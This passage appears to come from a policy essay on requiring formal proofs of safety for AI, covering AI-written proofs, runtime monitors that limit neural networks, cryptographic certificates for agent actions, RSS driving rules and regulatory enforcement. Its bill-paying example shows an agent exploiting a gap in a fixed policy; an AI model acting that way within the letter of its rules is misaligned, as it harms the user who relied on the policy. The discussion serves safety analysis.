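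AI may also reduce the work needed to establish that verification tools can be trusted. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* reports that AI agents built verified checkers for the output of automatic solvers, so a user no longer has to trust the solver. Rockwell Collins had studied a similar way of qualifying its model checker for aviation.

Frequent updates are a weaker objection to proving code than they were in the 1990s, because proofs now take less work. Line 14's software went 18 years without a correction, so its developers could spread the cost of proof over a long life. Most software changes far more often. Kaashoek and Zeldovich updated their proofs for 26 new versions of xv6, with a median of 35 minutes of agent time and two prompts for each. The longest update took 12.2 hours, because the new version changed the specification as well as the code.

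These proofs cover programs that people or AI models wrote, not neural networks, and the limits on proving things about large networks remain. They make verified AI more likely mainly by making it cheaper to verify the conventional software around a network.

### Which kinds of AI meet the conditions

Past cases suggest five conditions under which a proof requirement is likely to work. They apply very differently to different uses of AI.

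| Condition | Control software | AI-written code | Monitors | General assistants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A specification everyone accepts | Often, from the hazard analysis | Where a standard defines the behaviour | For limits such as distance or speed | No |
| A gatekeeper who can refuse entry | Yes, in aviation and rail | Only inside a certified product | Where the product needs certification | Rarely |
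| Slow product change | Yes | No, but proofs are now quick to update | Yes, even if the network changes | No |
| A buyer who pays for safety | Operators and manufacturers | Some, mainly for security | Buyers who couldn't otherwise use the network | Few |
| Tools good enough to comply | Yes, for conventional code | Yes, for many programs | Yes | No |

**Control software** comes closest to the conditions on Line 14. If an AI model writes the program for a train's brakes in an ordinary language, the railway authority can judge it like any other program, and the specification already exists. If a neural network controls the brakes itself, this counts as a monitor case, because the provable part is the program that limits the network.

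AI-written code may not need a proof requirement. Many developers of security software would choose proof without one if people had already written the formal specifications and the proof cost a few hundred dollars, but they lack those specifications. Requiring suppliers to publish formal specifications for widely used libraries might therefore do more than requiring proofs, though nobody appears to have tried this.

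Monitors are the best candidates for a requirement that would increase the use of verified AI, because the developer can retrain the network without changing the monitor or its proof. The approach also extends beyond vehicles. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) proposes that an AI agent attach a certificate to each action, showing that the action satisfies a policy the user has fixed. The user's software checks the certificate without repeating the agent's computation.

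For example, a policy for an agent that pays bills might forbid payments above 500 and payments to accounts outside an approved list. The agent could still pay an approved supplier 400 twice for the same invoice, because the policy doesn't mention duplicates. A certificate that the agent follows the policy protects the user only from what the policy forbids.

A proof requirement for **general assistants** as a whole would fail the first condition because, as with the chatbot that must never give harmful advice, nobody can state the property to prove. A regulator could still require proof of a narrow property of the software around the assistant, such as that it can't send an email until the user has approved it. That proof would be useful, but it wouldn't establish whether the email is misleading.

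This suggests that a requirement is most useful for a fairly small range of properties, those that people can state and tools can prove but that buyers would not pay to have proved. A limit on what an autonomous machine can do is a good example. Where proof is already cheap, developers may adopt it without being required to, and where nobody can state the property, the requirement works as a ban.

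### Proofs about the physical world

Critics of provable AI safety object that mathematical proofs are about symbols, while AI systems act in the physical world. A proof can show that a lander's software has no internal errors, but not that the spacecraft will land. A proof about DNA screening would need a biological model that doesn't exist, and advanced AI may be good at finding proofs without being any better at supplying such models. The critics add that even with a valid proof about a DNA machine, a buyer can't easily tell whether the machine in the laboratory matches the one in the proof.

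*Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars* replies that these critics set the target too high. A proof can take the physics and certain assumptions as given, and show that the car won't cause a crash if they hold. Its example is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formal driving rules. A car that follows them can still be in a crash, but only because a sensor failed or somebody else broke the rules.

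The RSS rule for following another car resembles the train monitor, with one difference: the car in front needs some distance to stop as well. Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second. The rear car takes 0.5 seconds to react, may accelerate at 1 metre per second squared during that time, and then brakes at 4 or more. The car in front can't brake harder than 8. The rear car needs:

20 × 0.5 + ½ × 1 × 0.5² + 20.5²/(2 × 4) ≈ 62.7 metres

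The front car needs at least 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop. A gap of about 38 metres is therefore enough.

The guarantee depends on the assumption about the front car. If that car hits a fallen tree and stops dead, the rear car needs the full 62.7 metres and has only 38. Engineers could assume the worst and require the longer gap, but other drivers would keep pulling into it. So the proof holds only relative to a model, and someone has to decide which model is cautious enough.

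The reply works where a bounded model is good enough, as it often is in aviation and rail. On Line 14, RATP's engineers tested the real equipment to check the proof's assumptions. The critics are also right about inspecting the machine, but certified industries already do that work. For DNA, the same reply would be to check orders against a list of known pathogens and refuse anything doubtful, which would cause many false alarms.

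The critics are right about broad claims. An AI system that advises millions of people affects the world through what those people do next, and no bounded model of their behavior is both simple enough to use in a proof and conservative enough to trust.

### Rivals abroad

If one country requires proof, its developers pay for it and foreign rivals may not. For physical products, the country can apply the rule to imports. A foreign manufacturer needs European approval to sell an aircraft in Europe, just as Airbus does, so the requirement costs both the same in that market. Developers still face rivals without proof in other markets, unless those countries accept the same evidence. Aviation has reduced this problem through joint American and European standards, which let manufacturers use one set of evidence in both markets.

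Software delivered over the internet is harder to stop. A company could use an assistant that runs on a server abroad, or download a model and run it privately, without an inspector seeing it. Tegmark and Omohundro accept that their version of the requirement would have to be global, and ARIA no longer expects timely international agreement on gatekeepers. This objection is therefore serious for general assistants but fairly weak for trains, aircraft and medical equipment.

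### A ban, or a rule that nobody enforces

A requirement that no product can meet is in effect a ban. Whoever set it then comes under pressure to grant exceptions, as the British ministry did for the C-130J, or to drop the requirement, as both the ministry and RATP eventually did.

Developers would also have an incentive to meet the requirement with as little work as possible. If a law required "a formal proof of safety" without naming the property, a supplier could prove that its program never divides by zero and claim to comply. The authority therefore has to write or approve the specification itself, and employ people who can read it. RATP employed such people, but the customer for SHOLIS inspected none of the proofs.

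Supporters reply that tools improve once there is demand for them. The tools for Line 14 and Airbus did improve greatly while those projects depended on them. But demand alone didn't produce these gains. RATP and the French state paid for much of the work, and the engineers knew what they wanted to prove. The recent improvement in AI-written proofs came without any proof requirement, which weakens the case for using one to stimulate better provers.

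It is less certain that demand would also produce better specifications. It has helped in narrow fields, where Siemens and Alstom reused their B models from one métro to the next and RATP's engineers built up a collection of safety properties for interlockings. A requirement for monitors on driverless machines might create a similar collection, but general assistants have no first specification to build on.

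An authority could reduce the risk of a ban by requiring proof only for properties that at least one supplier has already proved on a real product, and by giving other suppliers a few years to catch up. But the first supplier would face no competition in the meantime, and its rivals would have good reason to challenge the rule. RATP ran into this problem with European competition rules.
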